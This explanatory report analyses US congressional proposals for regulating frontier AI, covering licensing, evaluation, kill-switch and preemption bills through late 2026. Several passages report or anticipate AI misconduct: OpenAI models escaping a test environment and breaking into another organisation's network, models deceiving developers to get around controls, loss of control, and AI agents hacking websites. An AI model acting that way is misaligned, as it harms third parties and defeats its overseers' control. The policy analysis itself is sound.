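House leaders started later and chose a more conventional format. In February 2024 Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, appointed 12 members from each party to a Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. Obernolte, who has a graduate degree in AI, chaired it, with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a degree in computer science, as co-chair. The members came from many of the committees that would handle AI bills. They included Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who now wants to halt construction of AI data centers.

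The task force reported on 17 December 2024. Its report has 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters, according to *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024). The chapters cover subjects from national security to farming. The outgoing Congress had less than three weeks left, and Republicans were about to control both chambers and the White House, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024). The task force therefore had no realistic chance of turning its findings into law before it disbanded.

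Obernolte, Lieu and their colleagues stated their approach to regulation more clearly than the senators had. They wanted existing agencies to regulate AI within their own fields, with the Food and Drug Administration overseeing AI in medical devices and bank regulators overseeing it in lending. The argument is that risk depends on how AI is used. An error in a tool that reads X-rays can kill a patient, while a similar error in a game may not matter, and the agency that knows medicine is best placed to judge the X-ray tool. The weakness is that one general-purpose model can serve hospitals, banks and hackers at once, and no sector agency is responsible for examining the model itself.

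The members also recommended that Congress legislate incrementally, passing narrower laws as problems became clear and revising them as AI changed, instead of trying to settle everything in one statute. This lowers the risk of writing a bad rule into law for decades. But it works only if Congress can legislate often enough to keep up, and its record on AI so far does not suggest that it can.

The House task force devoted a chapter of its report to preemption but did not take a side. It said Congress could set a floor for state rules, a ceiling, or some mixture with exceptions, each with benefits and drawbacks. It recommended studying the federal and state rules that already apply to AI.

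### What became of the recommendations

Congress never came close to approving $32 billion a year. The guests at the second forum had unanimously endorsed that target, but a 2023 deal on the federal debt limit had already capped most annual spending for two years. Congress has not passed the CREATE AI Act either. Some researchers have access to a pilot version of the research resource, which the National Science Foundation opened in January 2024, but not to the permanent program the senators wanted.

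The recommendation on sexual deepfakes did better. The four senators supported considering a law on intimate images published without consent, and Congress enacted the TAKE IT DOWN Act a year later. The roadmap probably contributed little to its passage. The bill's main Senate backers, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were not in the working group, and Melania Trump also supported it.

The working group's request on artificial general intelligence is more directly linked to a statute. The group asked committees to define the term better, assess how likely and how dangerous such systems were, and develop policy to match. Rounds, one of its four members, then introduced the 2025 bill that led to the Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The request only partly succeeded, since the committee's work is military and Congress removed the definition from the final text.

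In May 2025, five months after the task force's report and without waiting for its study of state and federal rules, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Obernolte later proposed the three-year preemption in the June 2026 discussion draft.

Obernolte has also moved away from relying on existing agencies alone. His FRONTIER Act would give developers of the most powerful models their own regulator, so that someone in government is responsible for the models themselves. The bill keeps part of the task force's approach, since sector agencies could still regulate AI in medicine or banking.

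## Which bills would require approval before a powerful model is released?

The clearest example is the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on 3 December 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, comes close by requiring developers to take part in federal testing before release, though their models would not have to pass. Several other bills would let officials stop a dangerous model without requiring every developer to get permission first.

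These approaches differ most when the government does nothing. Under a licensing rule, the model stays off the market until officials approve it. If officials can only block a release, the developer can go ahead unless they act in time.

### The Judiciary hearings of 2023

Congress first discussed licensing at length on 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, in a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology. Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee, and Hawley was its senior Republican.

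Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted a new agency to license the development of large models, write safety rules, and set tests that models must pass before public release, according to The Fashion Law's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker*. The agency could also revoke licenses. Altman wanted to exempt small companies and open-source projects below some capability threshold, and suggested that a model able to help create new biological agents should be above it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, also favored review before wide release, similar to Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review.

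Christina Montgomery argued for IBM's preferred approach, which was to write rules for particular risky uses and have existing agencies enforce them. Hawley raised a different doubt, saying that agencies usually end up captured by the industries they regulate, and asked why Congress shouldn't simply let people sue.

The second hearing, on 25 July, focused more on catastrophic risks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. He proposed that new models have to pass safety tests before release, including tests by outside parties and government security experts. This would in effect require approval, although Amodei did not insist on a new agency. He also admitted that the science of testing was immature and that developers could not easily find all of a model's bad behaviors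 before many people used it.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked governments to limit access to powerful systems and to fund research on defenses against any that escaped control. Stuart Russell wanted a new regulator, a way to switch off systems that break into other computers or copy themselves, and mandatory recalls of systems that violate the rules.

At the third hearing, on 12 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed licensing for advanced models. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, called uncontrollable general intelligence science fiction and argued that no country or company controls a chokepoint in AI development. If so, a US license would restrain only those who apply for one. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought audits and disclosure were half measures and wanted firm duties and some bans. Among the dissenters,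 Montgomery and Dally wanted to regulate uses, while Hartzog feared that Congress would adopt only procedural requirements.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Four days before the September hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for an AI law. It had five parts:

- Licensing. Companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. To hold a license, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, keep control of its data and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants.
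- Legal accountability. The oversight body and private plaintiffs could both take companies to court over privacy breaches, civil rights violations and other harms. Congress would also make clear that AI companies can't rely on Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online services from most liability for content supplied by others.
- National security. Export controls and sanctions would limit transfers of advanced models and chips to China, Russia and other adversaries.
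- Transparency. Developers would disclose information about training data, accuracy and safety. People would learn when they were dealing with an AI system, and the public would have a database of incidents.
- Consumers and children. People would have control over how AI systems use their personal data, and companies would face strict limits on generative AI for children. Someone who suffered an adverse decision by an AI system would have a right to human review.

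The first part addressed Hawley's worry about regulatory capture by setting strict conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff. The second part kept the lawsuits he had asked for in May, so the framework didn't rely solely on the regulator.

But the page left out most of the details that determine how strict a licensing law is. It had no computing threshold, no standard for refusing a license and no deadline for a decision. It also seems to have proposed licensing companies rather than each model, so a licensed company might have been able to release a new model without seeking approval again. The two senators never turned the whole framework into a bill.

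### The Romney–Reed proposals

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island) and Angus King (I-Maine) published a narrower plan. They dealt only with AI that could help someone cause a biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear disaster, and left bias, privacy and jobs to others.

Their framework would have applied at three stages. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power would report big customers to the government. A developer would notify the government before training a frontier model, and would have to build in safeguards and protect the model from theft. Before release, the developer would need a license. Licenses could be tiered, so that a model that posed little risk could be released without restrictions, while a riskier one might be available only to certain users. The senators listed four possible regulators (a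 council of existing agencies, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, or a new agency) but did not choose one of them.

They chose the Commerce Department in the bill that followed, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024). Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, joined as a fifth sponsor. The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the department, led by a Senate-confirmed official with national security experience. The office would design an evaluation for frontier models and review them before deployment. Eight agencies, including the National Security Agency and the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, would each lend it at least one employee for at least a year. The office could also hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules on pay and appointment.

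The bill defines a covered model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, is accessible to users in the United States, and is either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear development, radioactive materials or cyber capabilities. That would include foreign models that Americans can use. A company that fine-tunes a covered model, or trains it further, also counts as a developer, so the bill could apply to many firms that never trained one from scratch.

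"Deploy" means giving anyone outside the developer's custody access to the model, so it covers publishing a model for download but not using it inside the company. Excluding internal use looks like a larger gap now than it did in 2024. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, a group of senators recounted that OpenAI models escaped a test environment during an internal evaluation in July 2026 and broke into another organization's network. A review that begins only when a company wants to release a model would have come too late to prevent that.

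The sponsors introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, two weeks before that Congress ended and Romney retired. They may have meant it mainly as a draft for others to use.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill, S. 2938, in September 2025. It would create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Energy Department, which has long experience with classified work on nuclear weapons. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that participation would be mandatory for any developer whose systems pass a threshold of computing power, which the bill sets at 10^26 operations.

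The department would have 90 days after enactment to set up the program. It would then run classified tests, try at least as hard as real attackers would to defeat models' safeguards, and look for signs that a system could escape human control. Developers would have to hand over whatever the department requested, including code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run a copy of it). Each developer would get a formal report on its system.

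No one could deploy an advanced system unless its developer had met these duties. The penalty would be at least $1 million for each day of a violation. A few days of fines would be a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue, but keeping a product on the market in violation for a year would cost at least $365 million.

However, the bill bars deployment only if the developer does not take part. If a developer supplied everything the department asked for and its model did badly, officials could warn the company, the public or Congress about the danger, but they would need legal authority beyond the bill to stop the release.

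Hawley and Blumenthal left the choice of a permanent system for later. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for federal oversight of advanced AI, based on the test results, and update it every year. The department would also have to study whether AI could reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and how the government might respond, up to nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This order makes some sense, since legislators would have evidence from real models before deciding what a model must do to be approved. But a binding standard would need a second act of Congress, and the first has already been difficult to pass.

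In September 2026 the two senators pressed for a vote. In a letter to congressional leaders, they cited swarms of AI agents hacking public websites and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally, and that he wanted a more formal process so that it would continue.

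### The MONITOR Act

In December, Schiff went further than Hawley and Blumenthal with the MONITOR Act, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes as a full licensing regime for advanced models. The act is part of what his office's news release called a major AI safety package (Targeted News Service).

A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system of evaluations, and developers would need approval to release an advanced model. The regulator would rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess developers and their models, rather than do the testing itself. The government could also block dangerous models. States could keep stronger laws, which no earlier licensing plan had stated as clearly.

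This splits a job that S. 2938 would give to one department. Private evaluators can probably hire specialists faster than a federal agency can, and pay them more. But if developers choose and pay their evaluators, the evaluators have a reason to avoid being stricter than their competitors, and a regulator that runs no tests of its own may struggle to notice. Schiff seems aware of the danger. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), written in September, he praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and cited social media as an industry that Congress had let regulate itself.

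Two other bills that appeared in revised or draft form around then would not require a general license. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models against federal standards. Of these bills, only the SAFE AI Act currently has a Republican sponsor, and Schiff's bill would need Republican votes to pass the Senate.

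### Shutdown and prohibition bills

Some members would rather require a way to shut a model down. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a House bill in July 2026 that would require a human-operated "kill switch" in powerful frontier models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the bill would let Homeland Security order shutdowns only in certain emergencies. In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned in September to introduce a bill requiring developers to build in a shutdown mechanism, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

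A kill switch burdens developers less than a license does, and it can address a danger that nobody foresaw before release. But it works only on copies that the company controls. If someone has stolen the weights or the company has published them, shutting down the company's servers won't stop the other copies. Officials would also have to recognize the emergency in time and be willing to cut off a service that hospitals and businesses may depend on.

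A draft from Senate negotiators falls between a kill switch and a license. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models and given AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable steps against harm. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

A bill introduced on 23 September by Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. No company could get a license for such a system by passing tests. It would be hard to decide which systems to ban, because regulators would have to judge that a model was about to become superintelligent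 before anyone had seen what it could do.

### The case for approval before release

The main argument for requiring approval before release is that some harms can't be undone. Courts can make a company pay after an accident, and that threat gives it a reason to be careful. But if a model helped someone start a pandemic, the damage could far exceed everything the company owns, and compensation wouldn't bring back the people who died. A developer that can lose no more than it is worth will tend to take more risk than is good for everyone else.

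Congress has accepted this reasoning for other products. In 1937 a liquid form of an antibacterial drug, made with a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 Americans. The law did not require drugs to be tested for safety before sale. Congress added that requirement in 1938, and since 1962 manufacturers have also had to show that a new drug works. A new airliner design also needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration before it carries passengers.

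Aircraft certification also shows how approval can fail. The Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees and did not fully understand a flight-control system that contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Critics of AI licensing can cite this as evidence that certification may mean little. It seems to me a better argument for evaluators independent of the developer than for no evaluation.

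Support for outside evaluation is broader than support for licenses. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and a coalition ranging from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards set by government and mandatory independent evaluations before deployment inside or outside a company. They did not ask for a license. OpenAI has also moved toward audits. Altman had once called for an agency that issues licenses, but in 2026 the company backed third-party reviews under the FRONTIER Act, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports.

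### The objections

Licensing could protect the largest companies from competition. Lawyers, security staff and months of waiting would cost an established developer a small share of its budget but might put a new one out of business. Altman and Microsoft were among the first to ask for licenses, which added to this concern. Supporters reply that the usual computing threshold already exempts small developers, and that anyone who can pay for a training run that large can pay for tests. Romney and his colleagues wrote into their bill that new requirements should not bar new entrants. The supporters' argument holds for now, but it weakens as computing becomes cheaper and more firms cross a fixed threshold, and it offers little to companies that fine-tune a large model someone else built.

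Safety tests may not be good enough to support a decision on whether to approve a model. A drug trial measures a defined outcome in a defined group of patients. A test of a general-purpose model can show that it is able to do something dangerous, but a failure to find the danger may only mean that the testers did not try the right method, so a license could give false comfort. One answer is that companies already use the same imperfect tests to decide whether to release models, and they have a financial interest in the result, so poor tests are not a good reason to leave the decision with them. Another is to keep the technical details out of the statute. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a Washington think tank, makes this argument for the FRONTIER Act, which would license private verifiers and let their methods change as the science does. That would still leave open how much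 uncertainty should be enough to refuse a model.

The case for checking a model before release is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot recall the copies. But a regulator that worried about every later modification might never approve an open release, which would take useful tools away from researchers and small firms. The tiered license in the 2024 framework was meant to address this problem by still allowing low-risk models to be open.

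An approval requirement would be harder to enforce against foreign models. A US regulator can stop American companies from selling or hosting an unapproved Chinese model, but it can do little about someone who downloads it at home. In the August letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office, senators warned that unpredictable federal restrictions on American models were already giving customers more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight ones. Supporters of licensing can answer that clear rules would be less disruptive than improvised ones, and that the most capable American models may pose risks that weaker foreign ones don't, though this second argument holds only as long as American models stay ahead.

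The most practical objection to requiring approval is delay. AI companies release new models every few months, and each week of waiting does harm if the model would have helped doctors or found software flaws before attackers did. The length of the wait depends on details that a statute can settle. Companies planning a large merger, for example, notify the government and usually wait 30 days, after which they can close the deal unless officials ask for more information or sue. A new drug, by contrast, can't be sold until the FDA approves it, and the agency's goal for a standard review is about ten months. An AI law could set a short deadline and exempt minor updates. But if models are approved automatically when the deadline passes, an understaffed regulator will let through models it has not properly examined.

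Developers may now face something like approval whether or not Congress acts. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models, but ten days later the Commerce Department used a rarely invoked power against Anthropic. The Center for American Progress argues that this and the administration's other steps amount to a de facto licensing regime. A statute could at least state the grounds for refusing a model, set a deadline and give the company a way to appeal.

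## What would the FRONTIER and SAFE AI bills require of developers?

The FRONTIER Act would require developers of frontier models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Larger developers would also have to hire outside auditors. The SAFE AI Act, which three House members released as a discussion draft on 2 December 2026, would put government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet federal safety standards.

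Sponsors have revised these proposals quickly, so several versions are circulating, along with a draft that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress. The proposals differ most in who would evaluate the models, when the government could stop a model, and what would happen to state laws. The table also includes the MONITOR Act for comparison.

| Proposal (2026) | Who would evaluate | When the government could stop a model | State laws |
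|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Licensed private organizations | No emergency power | Overrides laws aimed at model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Private auditors, plus licensed organizations for the largest developers | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Registered private evaluators | After showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some |
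| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Private organizations, assigned to developers | If a model is dangerous | Keeps stronger laws |
| SAFE AI Act, December draft | Government staff inside companies | If a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Keeps stronger laws |
| MONITOR Act, December | Private organizations | By withholding approval, which every advanced model needs | Keeps stronger laws |

### The Great American AI Act

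Obernolte and Trahan published the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 as a 269-page discussion draft. Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would back a bill overriding state AI laws, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Trahan wrote that her motive was the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities.

Much of the draft had little to do with frontier models. *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists AI scholarships, employment forecasts, grants for open-source software security, and a rule requiring employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), some of the text came from existing bipartisan bills, including one to give CAISI a permanent basis in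 law.

The frontier rules would apply mainly to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Each would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent verification organization (IVO), licensed by CAISI, to check that the plan was good enough and that the company followed it. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were at immediate risk. Employees who suffered retaliation for reporting violations of federal AI law could get their jobs back, with double back pay. In exchange, states would be barred for three years from enforcing laws that specifically target AI model development.

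The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, kept only the rules for frontier models and changed most of them. It cut the usual incident deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, created emergency orders, and replaced CAISI as regulator with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It also narrowed the preemption clause but removed its three-year limit, and dropped the whistleblower section. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, had been concerned about the June draft. In a July news release carried by Capitol Releases, Purser called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date.

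### Three tiers of developer

The FRONTIER Act's text on Representative Trahan's website sorts companies into three tiers:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations.
- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

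The dollar figures cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies. AI development spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation. A company enters a higher tier only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. It then takes on new duties and keeps those of the tiers below.

The sponsors count spending so that smaller innovators can keep building without needless federal paperwork, according to a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. But the revenue test could let a dangerous project escape the strictest rules. A research lab with $12 billion from investors and nothing to sell might train a model as powerful as any on the market, and it would face less government scrutiny than a company with many customers.

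The Under Secretary could raise any of the thresholds but not lower them. That makes sense for the monetary thresholds, since inflation and rising budgets would otherwise bring more companies under the law. It makes less sense for the computing threshold, because better training methods could produce dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and the regulator could not cover them without a new act of Congress.

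The definition might also cover companies that only adapt someone else's model. The bill counts the computation used in a model's original training together with any later fine-tuning. A small firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model above the threshold could therefore become a frontier developer, although the wording could also be read as counting only the firm's own computation. The firm would have only the lowest tier's duties, but these include a report on each new model and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

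### What developers would publish and report

Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report would cover basic facts such as the model's languages and intended uses, as well as restrictions on its use and the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments. A developer could redact trade secrets or security details, but would have to explain the redactions and send the regulator a full copy. Knowingly giving false information would be a violation.

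Developers would also have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they have good reason to think one has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

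If an incident puts someone in immediate danger of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. These rules would apply to unreleased models. The escape of OpenAI's models from a test environment in July would probably count as a loss of control, though the bill does not define that term.

Large developers would also have to publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework would describe which capabilities the company considers dangerous, how it tests for them, how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and how it protects model weights. A company that didn't follow its own framework would be violating federal law.

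A rule of this kind can encourage developers to make vague promises, because those are harder to break. To limit this, the bill would require the Under Secretary to issue regulations within 180 days that set minimum requirements for frameworks. How much a framework must contain would depend heavily on those regulations, which the Under Secretary would review every year.

Large developers would have to send the regulator a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They would also have to register each year and disclose their main owners. The bill forbids them to develop or operate a frontier model without a current registration but gives the regulator no grounds to refuse one, so registration would not work as a license.

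Employees may be the first to know that a company has hidden an incident. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report one confidentially to the regulator, but it would not protect employees from being fired for doing so. The bill would probably leave California's whistleblower protections in place, because its preemption clause concerns disclosures and reports by developers, not by their staff. Employees in states without such protections would have to rely on general employment law.

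### Who checks the developers

The FRONTIER Act divides outside review into two jobs. One is an annual audit, for which a large developer would hire an auditor to check whether it had followed its own framework. The auditor would have access to records, staff and systems. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

Very large developers would also hire an IVO to assess whether the framework and the company's other safeguards were adequate. An IVO would need a federal license, and to get one it would have to submit its methods for approval and show that it was independent of the AI industry.

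The IVO would report at least every six months to the company and the regulator at the same time. The company would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it planned to fix, and the IVO would have seven days to give an opinion on whether those fixes were enough. By day 30, the company would send the regulator the main findings and the IVO's opinion. If new evidence undermined a favorable finding, the IVO would have seven days to file a supplemental report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time.

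An IVO could recommend corrections, but ignoring them would not in itself violate the bill. The company would have to say what it intended to do, and the regulator would learn if the answer was inadequate. If the IVO concluded that the problem posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the problem to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours so that the Secretary could consider an emergency order. For less urgent failures, the company would mainly face pressure from publicity and the possibility of further assessments.

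The IVO would judge whether a company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. For example, a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that killed 1,000 people would have an expected loss of one life. If the model also helped doctors save 50 lives, it could meet this standard on a simple calculation, though many people would not accept that chance of such an attack. The bill gives no method for comparing lives with money, and sets no level of risk that would be unacceptable whatever the benefits.

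Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that companies would do this weighing themselves when deciding whether to release a model, despite their strong incentive to release it. The IVO's review would only partly limit that freedom, because a company could deploy a model between two assessments and would not need the IVO's consent.

Developers could pay their annual auditors, which is another weakness. The fee could not depend on the result, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other, but auditors would still have a reason to keep their clients happy. The bill leaves the rules on IVOs' funding and conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. The pressure to please clients could be greater for IVOs because only a few very large developers would hire them, so losing one could cost an IVO much of its income.

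The bill gives IVOs a reason to be strict. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if models it verified failed to meet the standard, unless the IVO had identified the failure and recommended adequate corrections that the developer ignored. But victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Some protection may be necessary to attract firms to the job, since one lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt them. But limiting lawsuits this way leaves the regulator as the main check on a careless IVO.

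Licensed IVOs would also take time to appear. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year to hire an IVO after the first suitable one was licensed. Even with fast licensing, some assessments might not begin until about 18 months after enactment. The White House is moving sooner on ordinary audits. Hashim and colleagues report that its task force on advanced AI has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

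### How an emergency order would work

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk that is present or impending. An order could cover training and internal use as well as release. It could also be partial, for example by blocking one feature or requiring a particular safeguard. The process would have three main stages:

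1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination of risk. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts at most 45 days.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, share the information behind the order, and show that adequate evidence supports it.
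3. If the risk remains, the Secretary can issue a final order with a written finding and the facts behind it. This lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, each time on a new finding.

The deadlines are tight for the government too. If a developer requested a hearing on day 10 and the decision came on day 40, the Secretary would have five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expired. The Secretary could not then issue another provisional order unless the facts had materially changed.

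A developer could bring a constitutional challenge to a provisional order immediately, but could not contest it in court on other grounds until the Secretary issued a final order. A mistaken order could therefore keep a product off the market for 45 days without a judge's review. The Secretary who issued the order, or someone the Secretary chose, would decide the hearing.

A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC and then appeal to the DC Circuit. The judges would have to move quickly and could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

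The bill would make this process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In June, the Commerce Department used an older law against Anthropic. Under the bill, officials could not use an older law to avoid the process's deadlines if this kind of risk were a substantial part of their reason. They could still act on other grounds.

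An emergency order, like a kill switch, would do little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The order would cover modified versions of a model and later models trained in substantial part on that model's outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted in concert with them. It would probably not bind a stranger running the weights independently.

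The FRONTIER Act has no exemption for open-weight models. For a model already on the market, publishing its weights can count as a "substantial modification" that requires a new transparency report. An IVO might also judge an open release more harshly than a closed one, which might discourage some useful open releases. The bill doesn't require advance approval, though, so a developer that thought the benefits outweighed the risks could still publish the weights.

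### Two developers under the FRONTIER Act

Two hypothetical companies, Juniper and Meridian, have each trained a model above the computing threshold. Juniper is a well-funded research lab with few customers, and Meridian sells AI services around the world.

| | Juniper | Meridian |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | $200 million | $40 billion |
| AI development spending over 36 months | $12 billion | $60 billion |
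| Tier | Large | Very large |
| Main duties | Framework, annual audit, registration, internal-risk summaries, transparency reports, incident reports | The same, plus IVO assessments at least every six months and responses to their findings |
| Maximum civil penalty for one 30-day violation | $30 million | $30 million |
| Maximum civil penalty for defying an emergency order for 30 days | $300 million | $300 million |

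Juniper has spent enough for the top tier but hasn't earned enough, so it does not need an IVO.

Most violations carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day. If either company failed to publish a framework for 30 days after its deadline, it could owe up to $30 million. If Meridian also refused to give its IVO access during those 30 days, that would be a separate violation, and the maximum would double to $60 million. Failing to register carries a lower penalty of $10,000 a day, or $300,000 for 30 days.

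Defying an emergency order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day. Anyone who willfully violated the order could also face a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation and up to 10 years in prison.

The ordinary penalty would be a far greater burden on Juniper than on Meridian. Thirty million dollars is 15 percent of Juniper's revenue for three years, but less than Meridian earns in an average day. The emergency penalty would take about 27 percent of Meridian's average daily revenue, so the threat of prison may matter more to its executives. The US attorney general and state attorneys general who had opted in to receive reports could also ask a court to order compliance, but only federal officials could enforce an emergency order.

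### The preemption clause

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reports to government. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets. States could still apply general laws to developers, regulate the businesses that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own use of AI.

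This leaves states more power than the June draft, which would have overridden any law specifically aimed at AI model development. But Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the new clause's limits on states have no expiration date.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, identified another danger. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules, the ban on state rules could remain, because nothing in the bill ties preemption to the federal duties that are supposed to replace the state ones. A sentence voiding either provision if the other is struck down would fix this.

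The timing could also leave a gap. The ban has no start date of its own, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, while large developers would have a year to publish frameworks and arrange their first audits. The ban would also cover every AI developer, including those below the 10^26 threshold, which have no duties under the federal bill. States could not require even these smaller developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks.

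### Trahan's November revision

Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act in November 2026 that would set minimum federal standards and let states keep or adopt stronger rules. Neither this bill nor the SAFE AI Act nor the MONITOR Act would override state law, which Hashim and colleagues called a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

The other main changes respond to gaps in the July text. The regulator could order a developer to make corrections, so the company alone would no longer decide whether to follow an IVO's advice. Developers would be assigned evaluators, which would remove much of an evaluator's incentive to please a client. Developers would also have to report near misses. Aviation regulators have long collected such reports because near misses are more common than crashes and can reveal the same faults before anyone dies.

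The revision still contains no binding federal safety standards, such as a test that every model would have to pass. Companies would have to show that they managed risk well. Hashim and colleagues consider the revision the least prescriptive of the three bills.

Obernolte has not joined the revised bill, although Trahan has said the two are still talking. Obernolte had spent months trying to win Democratic support for overriding state laws, so making federal law a minimum that states could exceed removed one of his main reasons to sponsor the bill.

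### Anthropic's draft

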